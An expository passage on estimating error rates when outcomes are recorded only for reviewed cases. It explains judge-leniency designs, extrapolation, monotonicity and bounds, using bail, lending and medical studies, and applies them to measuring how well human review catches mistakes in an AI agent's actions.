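Detaining 20 of the 90 at random would have prevented about 4 missed hearings and left 14. The strict judges therefore chose better than chance, and the algorithm outperformed them.

The analyst does not have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judges released all 70 of the people who remain. The analyst only moves people from release to detention, and a detained person cannot miss a court date. Moving someone from detention to release would require an outcome that nobody recorded.

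Contraction requires that cases be assigned to judges at random, or in an equivalent way, and that judges differ in leniency. Judges must also affect the outcome only through the decision to release. A lenient judge who also phoned defendants to remind them of the date would spoil the comparison. Finally, the lenient judges must have heard enough cases. If they had heard only 100, the 95% confidence interval around 9 missed hearings would run from about 4 to 16, which includes the strict judges' 12.

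The method also cannot assess release rates above that of the most lenient judges, here 90%, because doing so would require outcomes for people whom no judge released.

Below the ceiling, the result depends on both the lenient judges' decisions and the algorithm's, because the 10 people whom the lenient judges detained stay detained whatever the algorithm would have done with them. Suppose the algorithm on its own would have released 4 of those 10 and detained 4 others in their place. Nobody knows how the first 4 would have behaved, so the algorithm's true total of missed hearings is uncertain by up to 4, which is more than the difference of 3 between the algorithm and the strict judges.

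### Whom New York's stricter judges detained

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied judges' pretrial release decisions for 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers set aside part of the data, trained boosted decision trees on 443,751 cases and tested them on another 110,938. New York law tells judges to consider only whether the defendant will return to court, so the outcome that the paper calls "crime" is a missed court date. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

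Among the riskiest 1% of defendants, the algorithm predicted that 62.6% would miss court. Judges released almost half of this group, and 56.3% of those released missed it. The judges may have failed to see the risk, or they may have seen it and been willing to jail people only at even higher risk. We can tell these explanations apart by comparing judges, but not from one judge's record alone. If judges rank defendants by risk and differ only in how much risk they accept, a stricter judge should detain the riskiest of the people a lenient judge would release.

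Because New York does not assign judges by lottery, Kleinberg and colleagues used the court roster to compare only judges who sat in the same borough and courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week. Within these groups, the average characteristics of defendants did not vary with the judge's leniency. The comparison used 577 groups, each with at least five judges, with an average of 909 cases per group.

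The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of their defendants, and the second-most-lenient fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. Those stricter judges could have drawn all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% came from that group. The rest were people the algorithm rated as less risky.

The stricter judges would have prevented more missed court dates by detaining defendants in the algorithm's order. The second fifth raised detention by 6.6 percentage points and reduced missed dates by 9.9%. Detaining the same number of the defendants released by the lenient judges, but in the algorithm's order, would have reduced missed dates by 20.1%. A 9.9% reduction would have required only 2.8 points of extra detention. Across all four stricter fifths, judges raised detention by 13.0 points on average and reduced missed dates by 18.7%. The algorithm's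 order would have reduced them by 32.9% with the same amount of detention, or by 18.7% with 6.3 points.

These figures use no invented outcomes for detained people, but they depend on the assumption that, at each level of predicted risk, the people released by lenient judges are as risky on average as those released by strict judges. If the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger in the courtroom, they would already have detained the defendants who were riskier than their files suggested, and the algorithm would get credit for the judges' work.

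Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the more lenient judges were especially perceptive. They trained a model only on defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, then used it to predict how defendants released by stricter judges had behaved. If the lenient judges had been especially perceptive, the predictions would have been too low, but the predictions were close to the actual rates at every level of risk.

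A second test used judges whose own release rates varied between courthouses and months. After adjustment for predicted risk, a judge's higher release rate had no detectable relation to missed court dates. This is weaker evidence because two effects could cancel out. A judge might release more people because the defendants seem safer in unrecorded ways, which would mean fewer missed dates, or because the judge has become more lenient, which would mean more.

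### Gains that depend on imputed outcomes

The larger figures in the paper are for a different scenario, in which the algorithm ranks every defendant and the court follows its ranking. The court would then release some people whom judges had detained. Kleinberg and colleagues assigned these people the outcomes of released defendants with similar recorded features, which assumes that labels are missing at random. On that assumption, the court could either keep its release rate and have 24.7% fewer missed court dates, or keep the same number of missed dates and cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%, a reduction of about 42%.

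Both figures also assume that judges would comply fully. But the imputation matters less than it might seem, particularly for the first figure, because most of that gain comes from jailing high-risk people whose outcomes are on record because judges had released them.

The researchers then made the extreme assumption that every defendant whom the most lenient fifth of judges would have detained would have missed court if released. The estimated reduction in missed court dates fell to 58.3% of its original size, or roughly 14% fewer missed dates. The estimated reduction in jailing fell to 44.2% of its original size, or roughly 19% fewer people in jail. Even this calculation relies on differences in leniency, because the lenient judges' release rates determine how many of the detained defendants are assumed to miss court.

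Judges may also have had aims that the algorithm did not include. A judge who worried about public safety, despite the law, might detain someone likely to be arrested again but sure to appear in court. The simulated ranking would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1%, so this probably does not explain the whole gap.

### A judge who releases everyone

Contraction works only up to the release rate of the most lenient judge, but estimating the misconduct rate for all defendants requires outcomes beyond that rate. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) describes a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If her cases were randomly assigned, the misconduct rate among the people she released would be close to the rate for all defendants, and the selective labels problem would disappear.

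New York has no such judge, although some release 85% of defendants or more. Arnold and colleagues therefore estimate what her record would have looked like. For each judge j, they calculate

πⱼ = P(D=1 | judge j), the share released

ρⱼ = P(Y=1 | D=1, judge j), the misconduct rate among those released

They then fit a line through the judges' points and take its value at π = 1. They prefer a local regression, which fits a curve and gives the most weight to the judges with π closest to 1.

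In the invented court, 12 of the 70 defendants whom the strict judges released missed a hearing (17.1%), as did 18 of the 90 whom the lenient judges released (20%). Extending a straight line through these two points to full release gives an estimate of 21.4%. The analyst could equally well plot missed hearings per 100 defendants heard, which are 12 and 18, and extending that line gives 21%. The estimates differ because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other, and the analyst cannot tell from the records which is right.

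Economists call this approach *identification at infinity*. It works if the line or curve is accurate near full release, and the risk of error grows with how far the analyst has to extend it. If the most lenient judge releases 98 of 100 defendants, only 2 outcomes are unknown, but if she releases 70, a curve that fits every judge well can still be badly wrong about the other 30.

The same extrapolation can correct a model's training. A linear regression needs only a few averages from the data, including the average outcome and the average of the outcome multiplied by each feature. Arnold and colleagues extrapolated each average to what it would be if every defendant were released, then used the results to build a model for all defendants. They report that its mean squared error was about 12.5% lower than that of a model trained only on released defendants. They calculated that error from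 the same extrapolated averages, so the improvement is not an independent check on the extrapolation.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Many courts give judges a risk score and let them ignore it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used extrapolation to find out whether judges improve on the algorithm when they override it. They studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

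A judge may override the score because she wants to release more people than the score's designers did, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct rate that would result if the 85% with the lowest scores were released. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends.

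The benchmark requires outcomes for low-scoring defendants whom judges detained. For each score cutoff, the researchers estimated these outcomes by extrapolating to what would happen if judges released everyone below it. This is safer than a single extrapolation for all defendants, because many judges already release a large share of the people below most cutoffs.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

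The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and the differences between judges were not just luck. After adjusting for noise, judges' performance in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance in the second half. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Of the personal characteristics examined, only a past career in law enforcement predicted performance, and judges with that background did worse.

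The comparison with random release is sensitive to the estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everyone. That is lower than the 15.9% observed among those released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, the two figures imply that only about 9% of the detained would have committed misconduct. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. At the top of its 95% confidence interval, about 20% of the detained would have committed misconduct, which would mean that judges detained riskier people than they released.

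The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and allowed any outcome for the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without the random assignment of judges, the same records would be consistent with any share from 0% to 98%.

### Monotonicity

Many studies use differences between judges for another purpose, to estimate what happens to defendants whose fate depends on which judge they get. In the invented court, the lenient judges release 20 more people per 100 than the strict ones and see 6 more missed hearings. Dividing one by the other gives

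(18 − 12) / (90 − 70) = 30%

We can conclude that 30% of the extra people released by lenient judges miss a hearing only if we assume *monotonicity*, which means that lenient judges would release everyone whom strict judges would release, and some others.

Suppose instead that the strict judges detain 25 people whom the lenient ones would release, but release 5 whom the lenient ones would detain. The strict judges still detain 20 more people overall. If 10 of the 25 and 4 of the 5 would miss a hearing if released, the difference in missed hearings is still 6, although the true rates in the two groups are 40% and 80%. The court's totals would be the same if 6 of the 25 and none of the 5 would miss a hearing, which makes the rates 24% and 0%. Dividing 6 by 20 gives 30% in both cases, but neither group has that rate in either case.

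*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (Mungan, 2026) lists four conditions for such studies: judges are assigned at random, they differ in leniency, they affect the outcome only through their decisions, and monotonicity holds. Monotonicity is hard to check because each defendant normally gets one judge, and nobody sees what the others would have decided. A weaker version, *average monotonicity*, allows some exceptions and requires only that each person's chance of release tend to rise with the judge's leniency.

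Strict monotonicity implies that two judges with the same release rate release the same people. Evidence from several settings contradicts this. Norris (2017) estimates in *Judicial Errors* that Canadian refugee judges who approve the same share of claimants disagree on 13% of all claimants. In the override study, judges with similar release rates had quite different misconduct rates. Chan and colleagues, as Mungan recounts, found that radiologists who more often diagnosed pneumonia in healthy patients also missed it more often in sick ones. A radiologist who differed only in having a lower threshold for diagnosis would make more false diagnoses but miss fewer cases.

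Differences in skill can produce such patterns even when every judge has the same goal. Suppose 20 of every 100 defendants would miss a hearing if released. A careful judge misjudges 10% of those 20 and 10% of the other 80, while a careless judge misjudges 30% of each group.

| | Careful judge | Careless judge |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss a hearing, detained | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Would attend, detained | 8 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
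| Released in total | 74 | 62 |
| Missed hearings among the released | 2 | 6 |

The careless judge looks stricter because most defendants are harmless, and a judge who makes more mistakes detains more of them. But this judge is also more likely to release the defendants who would miss a hearing, which violates even average monotonicity. The earlier division now gives (2 − 6) / (74 − 62), or −33%, as if releasing 12 more people had prevented 4 missed hearings.

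Mungan proves that average monotonicity fails in this way when judges get equally informative evidence about both kinds of defendant and have no strong leaning towards either decision. The assumption may hold if judges differ a lot in how readily they detain but only a little in skill. Researchers disagree about how much violations matter in practice. A study of judges voting in panels, which Mungan cites, found possible violations in about 4% to 11% of cases and argued that they would cause little bias.

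Contraction does not need monotonicity, because the analyst works from the lenient judges' actual releases, and it doesn't matter whether the strict judges released a subset of the same people. Extrapolation to full release does not need it either, which both Arnold and colleagues and Angelova and colleagues count as an advantage. If judges' skill varies but is unrelated to their leniency, good and bad judges lie above and below the line at every level of leniency, and extending the line to full release still gives the right estimate.

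But differences in skill can distort extrapolation too. A line through the careful and the careless judge predicts a rate of about −12% at full release, although the true rate is 20%. Skill alone determines how many people each of these judges releases, so their records can't be used to infer what would happen if a judge released everyone. Angelova and colleagues report that their better judges were spread evenly across the range of release rates, which makes this problem less likely in their data.

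The methods therefore rely on different assumptions:

| Method | Needs random assignment? | Needs monotonicity? | Other main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | Yes | No | A judge at least as lenient as the rule under test |
| Failure rate of the extra people released | Yes | Yes, at least on average | Judges affect outcomes only through release |
| Extrapolation to full release | Yes | No | The fitted line or curve holds up to 100% |
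| Imputation from similar released defendants | No | No | Labels missing at random |

An analyst using contraction must also rule out special skill among the lenient judges before crediting the algorithm for a good result, as Kleinberg and colleagues tried to do.

### The most thorough reviewer

People label an agent's actions by reviewing them, so the reviewer who checks the largest share of actions takes the place of the most lenient judge. The invented log of 10,000 actions cannot support this design, because one rule with one threshold decided which actions to flag. An operator needs several teams that review different shares of comparable actions.

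Suppose there are three:

| Share of actions reviewed | Errors found per 100 actions | Errors per 100 additional actions reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 1 |

The operator can estimate how many errors a team would find if it reviewed everything by extending the trend to a review rate of 100%. A straight line through the last two points gives 3.1 errors per 100 actions. A quadratic curve through all three gives about 2.9. The curve can't be quite right, because it falls slightly after a review rate of 95%, and reviewing more actions cannot reduce the number of errors found.

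The last column lets us estimate the total without a curve. The thorough team leaves 20 of every 100 actions unreviewed. If those contain errors at a rate no higher than the 1% found in the previous step, they add at most 0.2, and the total lies between 2.9 and 3.1. This calculation does need monotonicity, because the figures in the last column make sense only if each team reviews everything the less thorough teams would review. Nobody can guarantee that in court, but an operator can if software selects the actions by applying different thresholds to the same risk score, rather than reviewers picking them by hunch.

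Either total gives a useful estimate of the recall of the least thorough team's review rule. That team finds 2.0 errors per 100 actions, so its recall is 65% if the total is 3.1 (straight line) or 68% if it is 2.9 (quadratic). Calculated from the team's own records alone, recall would have been 100%. The choice of curve hardly affects the estimate because the other teams have already found most of the errors this team missed. The choice matters more, in relative terms, for the most thorough team, whose estimated share of missed errors is about 6% with the straight line and 1% with the quadratic.

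Sampling error adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve. If each team's figures come from 10,000 actions, the straight-line estimate of 3.1 has a standard error of about 0.3 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5 to 3.7. The estimate also depends on reviewers recognising errors equally well in every team. If people who review 80% of actions grow tired and miss more errors, the line flattens too early and the estimate for full review is too low.

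Contraction also carries over to agent review. In bail it can be used only to assess proposals to detain more people, whereas here it can be used only to assess proposals to review fewer actions, which operators are more likely to ask about. An operator considering a new risk score would take the 80 of every 100 actions that the thorough team reviewed, keep the 20 that the new score ranks riskiest and count the errors among them. If those 20 contain 2.4 of the 2.9 known errors, the new score does better than the team that reviews 20% and finds 2.0. The same comparison would show whether reviewers who choose for themselves what to inspect do better than the score, as the best 10% of judges did. It would not show how many errors a new score would find among the 20 actions that the thorough team did not review.

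### When users choose their own approval settings

Users of agent products already differ widely in how much they review, but they chose their own settings, probably with the work in mind. Because the work wasn't randomly assigned to them, an operator can't safely treat the cautious users as lenient judges and extrapolate from them.

This can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose the teams that review 80% of actions do so because they work on a fragile system, where 4.0 of every 100 actions are wrong, and they find 3.7 of them. The teams that review 50% work on ordinary projects, where 3.1 of every 100 are wrong, and they find 2.6. A straight line through these two points reaches 4.4 at full review, which is above the true error rate of either group. If the heavy reviewers were instead beginners giving the agent simple tasks, the estimate would be too low. In Anthropic's figures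 from February, experienced users approved more actions automatically, so settings probably vary with both the user and the task.

Comparing users only within the same project, task type and week would help, just as Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges only within the same courthouse and month. But in New York a roster determined which judge sat on a given day, whereas developers choose their own settings, even within the same project and week. A developer may choose a setting because a session has started to go wrong. The operator can check whether risk scores and types of action are similar at each setting. A large difference would rule the comparison out, but even if they are similar, developers may have chosen their settings for reasons that weren't recorded.

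The software could restore the design by choosing a review threshold at random at the start of each session, so that, apart from the amount of review, heavily and lightly reviewed sessions differ only by chance. The threshold should apply to the whole session rather than to each action, because a reviewer who blocks one command changes what the agent does next. Even then, heavy review could reduce the agent's later errors, which would break the condition that review affects only whether a label exists. The operator can avoid this by having people review the additional actions after the session ends, provided those actions are safe enough to run before review.

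Users may not accept a randomly assigned setting, but the operator can randomise the default and let them change it. The analysis must then compare sessions by their original default, even where the user switched, because users don't switch at random. Suppose the two defaults flag 20% and 50% of actions, and users' changes bring the actual review rates to 25% and 45%. The comparison is still fair, but the operator now has to extend the line from 45% to 100%, over more than half of the agent's actions. Giving a small random share of sessions a default of full review, and persuading most of those users to keep it, would reduce this extrapolation far more than adding sessions at the two lower settings.

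## What can be concluded when reviewers knew things the data do not record?

Suppose an agent deletes a folder called "tmp" in two sessions. The log shows the same command, path and low risk score for both deletions, so the review rule auto-approves them. In the second session, the user happens to see a message in which the agent mentions moving last month's invoices into that folder. She opens that deletion and finds that it was wrong. Nobody opens the other deletion, which was harmless. An analyst with only the log sees one deletion labelled as an error and no label on the other.

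A larger log would not help. Suppose a worrying message appears before 10 of 100 such deletions. Users open those 10 and find 5 errors, while the other 90 contain 1. Reweighting counts each of the 10 as 10 deletions and estimates 50 errors, although the true number is 6. No recorded feature separates the 10 from the 90, so a better model of the recorded features would give the same wrong estimate.

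The analyst can still assume a limit on how much the unlabelled actions differ from the labelled ones and calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest values of a quantity that the data and this assumption allow. Weaker assumptions are harder to dispute but give wider bounds.

### Assuming nothing about the unlabelled actions

In the example log, people labelled 1,100 of the 10,000 actions and found 202 errors. The other 8,900 could all be correct or all be wrong, so the error rate lies between 202 in 10,000 (2.0%) and 9,102 in 10,000 (91.0%). These are *worst-case bounds*, which the economist Charles Manski developed in work published from 1989 onwards. The gap between them equals the share of unlabelled actions, here 89 percentage points.

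The review rule's recall could be anywhere from 2% (200 of 9,102 errors) to 99% (200 of 202). An operator who uses the uncorrected log gets 99%, which is the best case and holds only if every unlabelled action was correct. The 20% error rate among flagged actions needs no bounds, because people reviewed them all.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, calculated worst-case bounds for 2,391 patients who were in a coma after their hearts had stopped and restarted. About 26% regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 14% had a known poor outcome. The other 60% died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest, so nobody knows how many would have recovered with continued full treatment. The recovery rate could be from 26% to 86%, a range Elmer and colleagues consider too wide to help doctors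 predict recovery.

Wide bounds can still settle a question if both ends lead to the same answer. If an operator allows an agent to work unattended only when its error rate is below 1%, the agent in the example does not qualify, since even the lower bound is 2.0%.

### Assuming unlabelled actions are no riskier than flagged ones

The review rule is supposed to flag the riskiest actions, so an operator might assume that unlabelled actions go wrong no more often than flagged ones, 20% of which were wrong. Under that assumption, the 8,900 unlabelled actions contain at most 1,780 errors, the upper bound on the overall error rate falls from 91.0% to 19.8%, and the rule's recall is at least 10%.

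The assumption fails if the risk score does not reflect a whole class of error. Suppose the score measures how much damage a command could do, so it is high for deletions and network requests and low for ordinary edits. If the agent gets a company's price-rounding rule wrong throughout the code, 4,000 harmless-looking edits might include 2,000 errors. The unlabelled actions would then have an error rate of more than 22%, even though the score worked as intended.

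The operator has some evidence against such a high rate, because people found only 2 errors in the 100 auto-approved actions they looked at. If people look mainly when something seems wrong, the actions they ignored should be no riskier than those 100. If 2% is the ceiling, there are at most 178 errors among the unlabelled actions, the overall error rate is at most 3.8% and recall is at least 53%. The correction for verification bias also gave 53%, but as an estimate rather than a lower bound. The assumption that the ignored actions are no riskier also fails if people mostly open actions that are quick to check, which might not include the price edits.

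### Varying the assumption

A *sensitivity analysis* shows how the answer changes as the assumption changes. Let the error rate among the 8,900 unlabelled actions be k times the 2% found among the auto-approved actions that people looked at. The unlabelled actions then contain 178k errors, and

recall = 200 / (202 + 178k)

| k | Error rate among unlabelled actions | Error rate among all actions | Recall |
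|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 91% |
| 1 | 2% | 3.8% | 53% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.6% | 36% |
| 10 | 20% | 19.8% | 10% |
| 50 | 100% | 91.0% | 2% |

Each assumption above corresponds to a value or range of k in this table. Labels are missing at random within the auto-approved group if k is 1, the comparison with flagged actions limits k to at most 10, and the worst case allows k up to 50.

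The operator can also start from a claim and find the value of k that would make it false. The claim that the rule flags at least half of all errors holds until the unlabelled actions contain 198 errors. This happens at a k of about 1.1, when unlabelled actions are only slightly riskier than the ones people looked at. A claim of 80% recall needs a k below about 0.27, so the operator would need a good reason to believe that people notice most of the trouble.

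The table treats the 2% as exact, but its 95% confidence interval has the same effect on recall as varying k from 0.1 to 3.5. The two uncertainties can also combine. If the true rate of actions going wrong is 7% among those looked at (the top of that interval) and twice that among the unlabelled ones, recall is 14%.

### Setting limits for each kind of case

A single k applies the same adjustment to every unlabelled case. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, let the adjustment differ between kinds of case. They define a *confounding function*, the gap in outcomes between unlabelled and labelled cases with the same recorded features:

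δ(x) = P(Y=1 | D=0, X=x) − P(Y=1 | D=1, X=x)

The rate of bad outcomes for all cases of that kind is then

P(Y=1 | X=x) = P(Y=1 | D=1, X=x) + P(D=0 | X=x) · δ(x)

The records supply every term on the right-hand side except δ(x), for which the analyst chooses a lower and an upper limit. Setting both limits to zero assumes that labels are missing at random. Letting δ(x) take any possible value gives the worst-case bounds.

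One way to set the limits is to assume that the rate among unlabelled cases lies between Γ₁ and Γ₂ times the rate among labelled cases with the same features. Parcelling uses one multiplier for each score band and gives one answer, whereas this method gives the answers for a range of multipliers. For the invented lender with two score bands, the assumption could be that refused applicants are between 1 and 1.5 times as likely to default as approved ones in the same band.

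| Score band | Share approved | Default rate, approved | Default rate, refused | Default rate, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 80% | 5% | 5% to 7.5% | 5% to 5.5% |
| Lower | 20% | 20% | 20% to 30% | 20% to 28% |

The default rate for all applicants is between 12.5% and 16.8%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the lower band, because most of its applicants have no label and its default rate is higher.

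The range can change the lender's decision. Suppose the lender breaks even at a default rate of 25%. If it assumes labels are missing at random, it will lend to everyone in the lower band, expecting 20% to default. Rambachan and colleagues derive the rule for a cautious lender. Such a lender compares the worst result of approving an applicant with the worst result of refusing. If refusing costs nothing, it judges each band by the top of its range. The top of the lower band's range is 28%, which is above the break-even rate, so the lender refuses applicants in that band. If the lender also counts the business it loses by refusing good borrowers, it has to weigh both ends of the range.

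Bounds on recall are harder to calculate when a new rule would flag some unlabelled actions, because the missing outcomes then affect both the number of errors caught and the total number of errors. Suppose a stricter rule would flag the original 1,000 actions plus 1,000 of the unlabelled ones, and k is between 0.5 and 2. If k is the same for every unlabelled action, recall is between 43% and 72%. But k could be 0.5 for the newly flagged actions and 2 for the rest, or the reverse, so recall could be anywhere from 40% to 75%. With many kinds of case, a computer has to search for the combinations of k values that give the lowest and highest recall. Rambachan and colleagues show that this search is a standard type of optimisation problem.

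Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Changing the limit they placed on hidden differences between funded and unfunded applicants considerably changed which applicants the model rated as low or high risk. They also tested an existing credit score and found that, if there were no hidden differences, it predicted default more accurately for people with higher incomes. They then calculated the *breakdown* level, which is how strong the hidden differences would have to be for that gap between income groups to disappear. Readers can judge whether differences of that size are plausible, but they can't determine from the bank's records whether they exist.

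The multipliers also require overlap between reviewed and auto-approved actions. If nobody has reviewed any actions of a particular kind, there is no observed error rate to multiply, and the true rate for the auto-approved ones could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

### Limits from a related outcome

The analyst can sometimes avoid choosing multipliers by deriving the limits from a *proxy outcome*, a related result that exists for every case. Rambachan and colleagues give the example of credit card default as a proxy for mortgage default. The method assumes that the proxy matches the true outcome equally often among labelled and unlabelled cases with the same features.

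For agent actions, the proxy could be a failed test soon afterwards. Suppose failed tests follow 3% of the unlabelled actions. Test results matched the reviewer's verdict for 95% of the auto-approved actions that people reviewed, so the analyst assumes that they are misleading for 5% of the unlabelled actions. If every failed test was a false alarm, false alarms make up 3 of those 5 percentage points and the other 2 are errors that no test caught, so the error rate is 2%. If every failed test revealed a real error and the tests missed another 5%, the error rate is 8%. Recall is therefore between 22% and 53%.

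Because errors are so rare, a match rate of 95% does little to narrow the range. If 2% of actions are wrong, an analyst who ignored the tests and called every action correct would be right 98% of the time. To be useful, a proxy for a rare error has to be far more accurate than one for a common outcome such as default among refused applicants.

### When bounds can prove a decision-maker wrong

Bounds can sometimes show that a judge made mistakes even though the judge saw things the data do not record. In New York, the riskiest defendants whom judges released missed court dates at a high rate. Showing that the judges made a mistake also requires an upper limit on the risk of the people they detained, because they may have accepted the high risk of those they released.

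Differences in leniency can supply that limit. Suppose a judge hears 100 defendants charged with minor offences and releases 80, of whom 4 miss a hearing. More lenient judges with comparable cases release 95 of every 100, of whom 5 miss a hearing. Even if all 5 defendants they detained would have missed one, the total would be 10 in 100. So at most 6 of the 20 defendants the first judge detained, or 30%, would have missed a hearing. If the same judge released defendants facing serious charges and half of them missed a hearing, that group was riskier than the minor-offence defendants the judge detained.

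Private information can't explain this if the judge applies the same risk limit to everyone. Everyone released would then be below the limit and everyone detained above it, so the detained could not be safer on average. But the judge may apply different limits, perhaps because they are reluctant to jail parents of young children, or may care more about violence than missed hearings. We also can't tell from the records whether the judge overestimated the risk of the minor offenders or underestimated the risk of the others.

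The same reasoning could show that someone reviewing an AI agent's actions spends time on safe ones while letting riskier ones run. The operator would first have to establish that the reviewer was trying to prevent the kind of error being counted.

### Comparing algorithms on accuracy and fairness

A lender may want to know whether another algorithm could be more accurate than its current one without treating groups less equally. Liu and colleagues study this using a *fairness-accuracy frontier*. An algorithm is on the frontier if no alternative improves accuracy for one group, or narrows the gap between groups, without making another of these measures worse. In their results for labels that are missing for unknown reasons, they measure accuracy by the share of wrong classifications in each group, and unfairness by the difference between the groups' rates of a given decision, such as approval.

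Missing outcomes do not change the approval gap, which depends only on decisions, but they do affect accuracy. Checking every possible set of missing outcomes would be impossible. Liu and colleagues prove that the analyst needs to check only the set most favourable to the current algorithm, in which the algorithm is right about every unlabelled case. An alternative that is still better under that assumption is better whatever the missing outcomes were.

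Suppose the current algorithm classifies 100 similar applicants as likely to default. The lender's staff approved 70 of them anyway, and 60 repaid. An alternative algorithm classifies all 100 as likely to repay. The worst case for the alternative is that all 30 refused applicants would have defaulted. It would then be wrong about 40 applicants (the 10 known defaults and the 30 refused), while the current algorithm would be wrong about 60. The alternative therefore makes at least 20 fewer mistakes, whatever the staff's reasons for refusing the 30. In a real comparison, the change must also not widen the approval gap.

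An alternative can win in this way only if it changes the decision for some kind of case that is labeled more than half the time. People looked at only 1.1% of the auto-approved actions in the example log, so the method couldn't show that flagging more of them would be better. It also treats a needless review and a missed error as equally bad, which few operators would accept. Liu and colleagues have not yet published an application to real data.

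### Adding a known total

Analysts can also narrow the range by adding facts from outside the records. If an operator knew from another source that 3% of all actions were wrong, the log would contain 300 errors, 98 of them among the unlabelled actions. The rule's recall would then be 67%, regardless of why people reviewed some actions and not others.

Balachandar and colleagues used the known rate of breast cancer in this way, as part of a model of both disease and testing. The model gives each patient a risk score

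r = Xβ + Z

where Z stands for what the doctor saw and the data omit. The chance that a doctor orders a test then depends on

αr + Xγ

where α measures how strongly doctors respond to risk and γ captures other influences on testing, such as poor access to health care. Fixing the overall disease rate is the *prevalence constraint*. The *expertise constraint* sets some parts of γ to zero, which assumes that those features affect testing only through risk. For example, the analyst might assume that two women with the same cancer risk are equally likely to have a mammogram, whatever their height.

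Balachandar and colleagues prove that fixing one unknown quantity does not, on average, make the estimates of the others less precise. In their tests on 200 simulated data sets, both constraints generally brought the estimates closer to the true values. But the simulated data obeyed the constraints, so the tests could not show what happens when a constraint is false. On the British breast cancer data, the model's risk estimates predicted diagnoses, and its conclusions were more plausible when it used the known cancer rate.

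If doctors share a mistaken belief, the expertise constraint can build it into the model. Suppose doctors wrongly believed that tall women were at higher risk and tested them more. A model that rules out any separate effect of height on testing could treat some of that extra testing as evidence of real risk. Test results would correct part of the error, but only for women who had tests. Researchers can exempt a feature from the constraint, but only if they already suspect a problem with it. Balachandar and colleagues exempted race, income, genetics and age because they had reasons to think that these influence testing apart from their effect on risk.

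A known total can also contain the same mistakes as the operator's own reviews. Suppose the 3% error rate came from careful reviews at another company, where reviewers overlooked the same misunderstood requirements as the operator's staff. If the true rate is 4% and the rule caught none of the additional errors, its recall is 50%, not 67%.

### Treating agreement between experts as a label

De-Arteaga and colleagues add labels for the cases on which experts consistently agree. They worked with records of 83,311 calls about 47,305 children to the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using the first call about each child. Their method fills in outcomes for calls that staff almost never investigate:

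1. The analyst trains a model to predict whether staff will investigate a call. This model has no missing labels, because every call has a decision.
2. If the predicted chance of investigation is below 5%, the analyst accepts the staff's judgement as the outcome and records that the child was not later placed outside the home.
3. The analyst adds these calls to the investigated ones and trains the risk model on both. The investigated calls can also be reweighted to represent the remaining uninvestigated ones, which assumes that labels are missing at random.

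The added labels did not change how well the model ranked calls in the county's real data. They helped considerably in the partly artificial version, which De-Arteaga and colleagues had built so that every dismissed call really was harmless. That improvement shows that the model can learn correct expert judgements, but it does not show that experts who agree are correct.

If staff share a misconception, the method adds it to the data as labels. Suppose they dismiss all 1,000 calls of a certain kind, and 50 of those calls concern children in danger. The analyst would record all 1,000 as safe, and the model would learn to dismiss such calls too. Tests on the enlarged data would then count these dismissals as correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues left shared misconceptions for later work. They also note that the added labels do not solve the problem of unobservables, because staff decisions vary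 when facts missing from the data matter, and those calls get no added label.

Copying the 5% threshold would give an operator a meaningless result. People looked at only 1.1% of auto-approved actions, so the method would mark all 8,900 unlabelled ones as correct and bring recall back to 99%. Nobody considered those 8,900 actions, whereas hotline staff at least considered each call before dismissing it. Agreement would be stronger evidence if several reviewers had examined the same action independently.

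### Asking experts what would have happened

Elmer and colleagues went further and asked experts to judge outcomes that never occurred. They recruited 38 specialists in care after cardiac arrest to review all 1,431 patients whose potential for recovery was unknown. Groups of three or four met by video, saw the case history, brain scans and recordings of brain activity, and could ask questions. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if full treatment had continued, choosing from seven categories that ranged from no chance to more than 50%. The reviews took 1,032 hours of experts' time and produced 4,381 estimates.

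All the experts put the chance of recovery below 1% for 36% of the patients, and all put it at 1% or higher for 16%. They disagreed about whether the other 48% had at least a 1% chance. Earlier research had found that clinicians regard this threshold as important.

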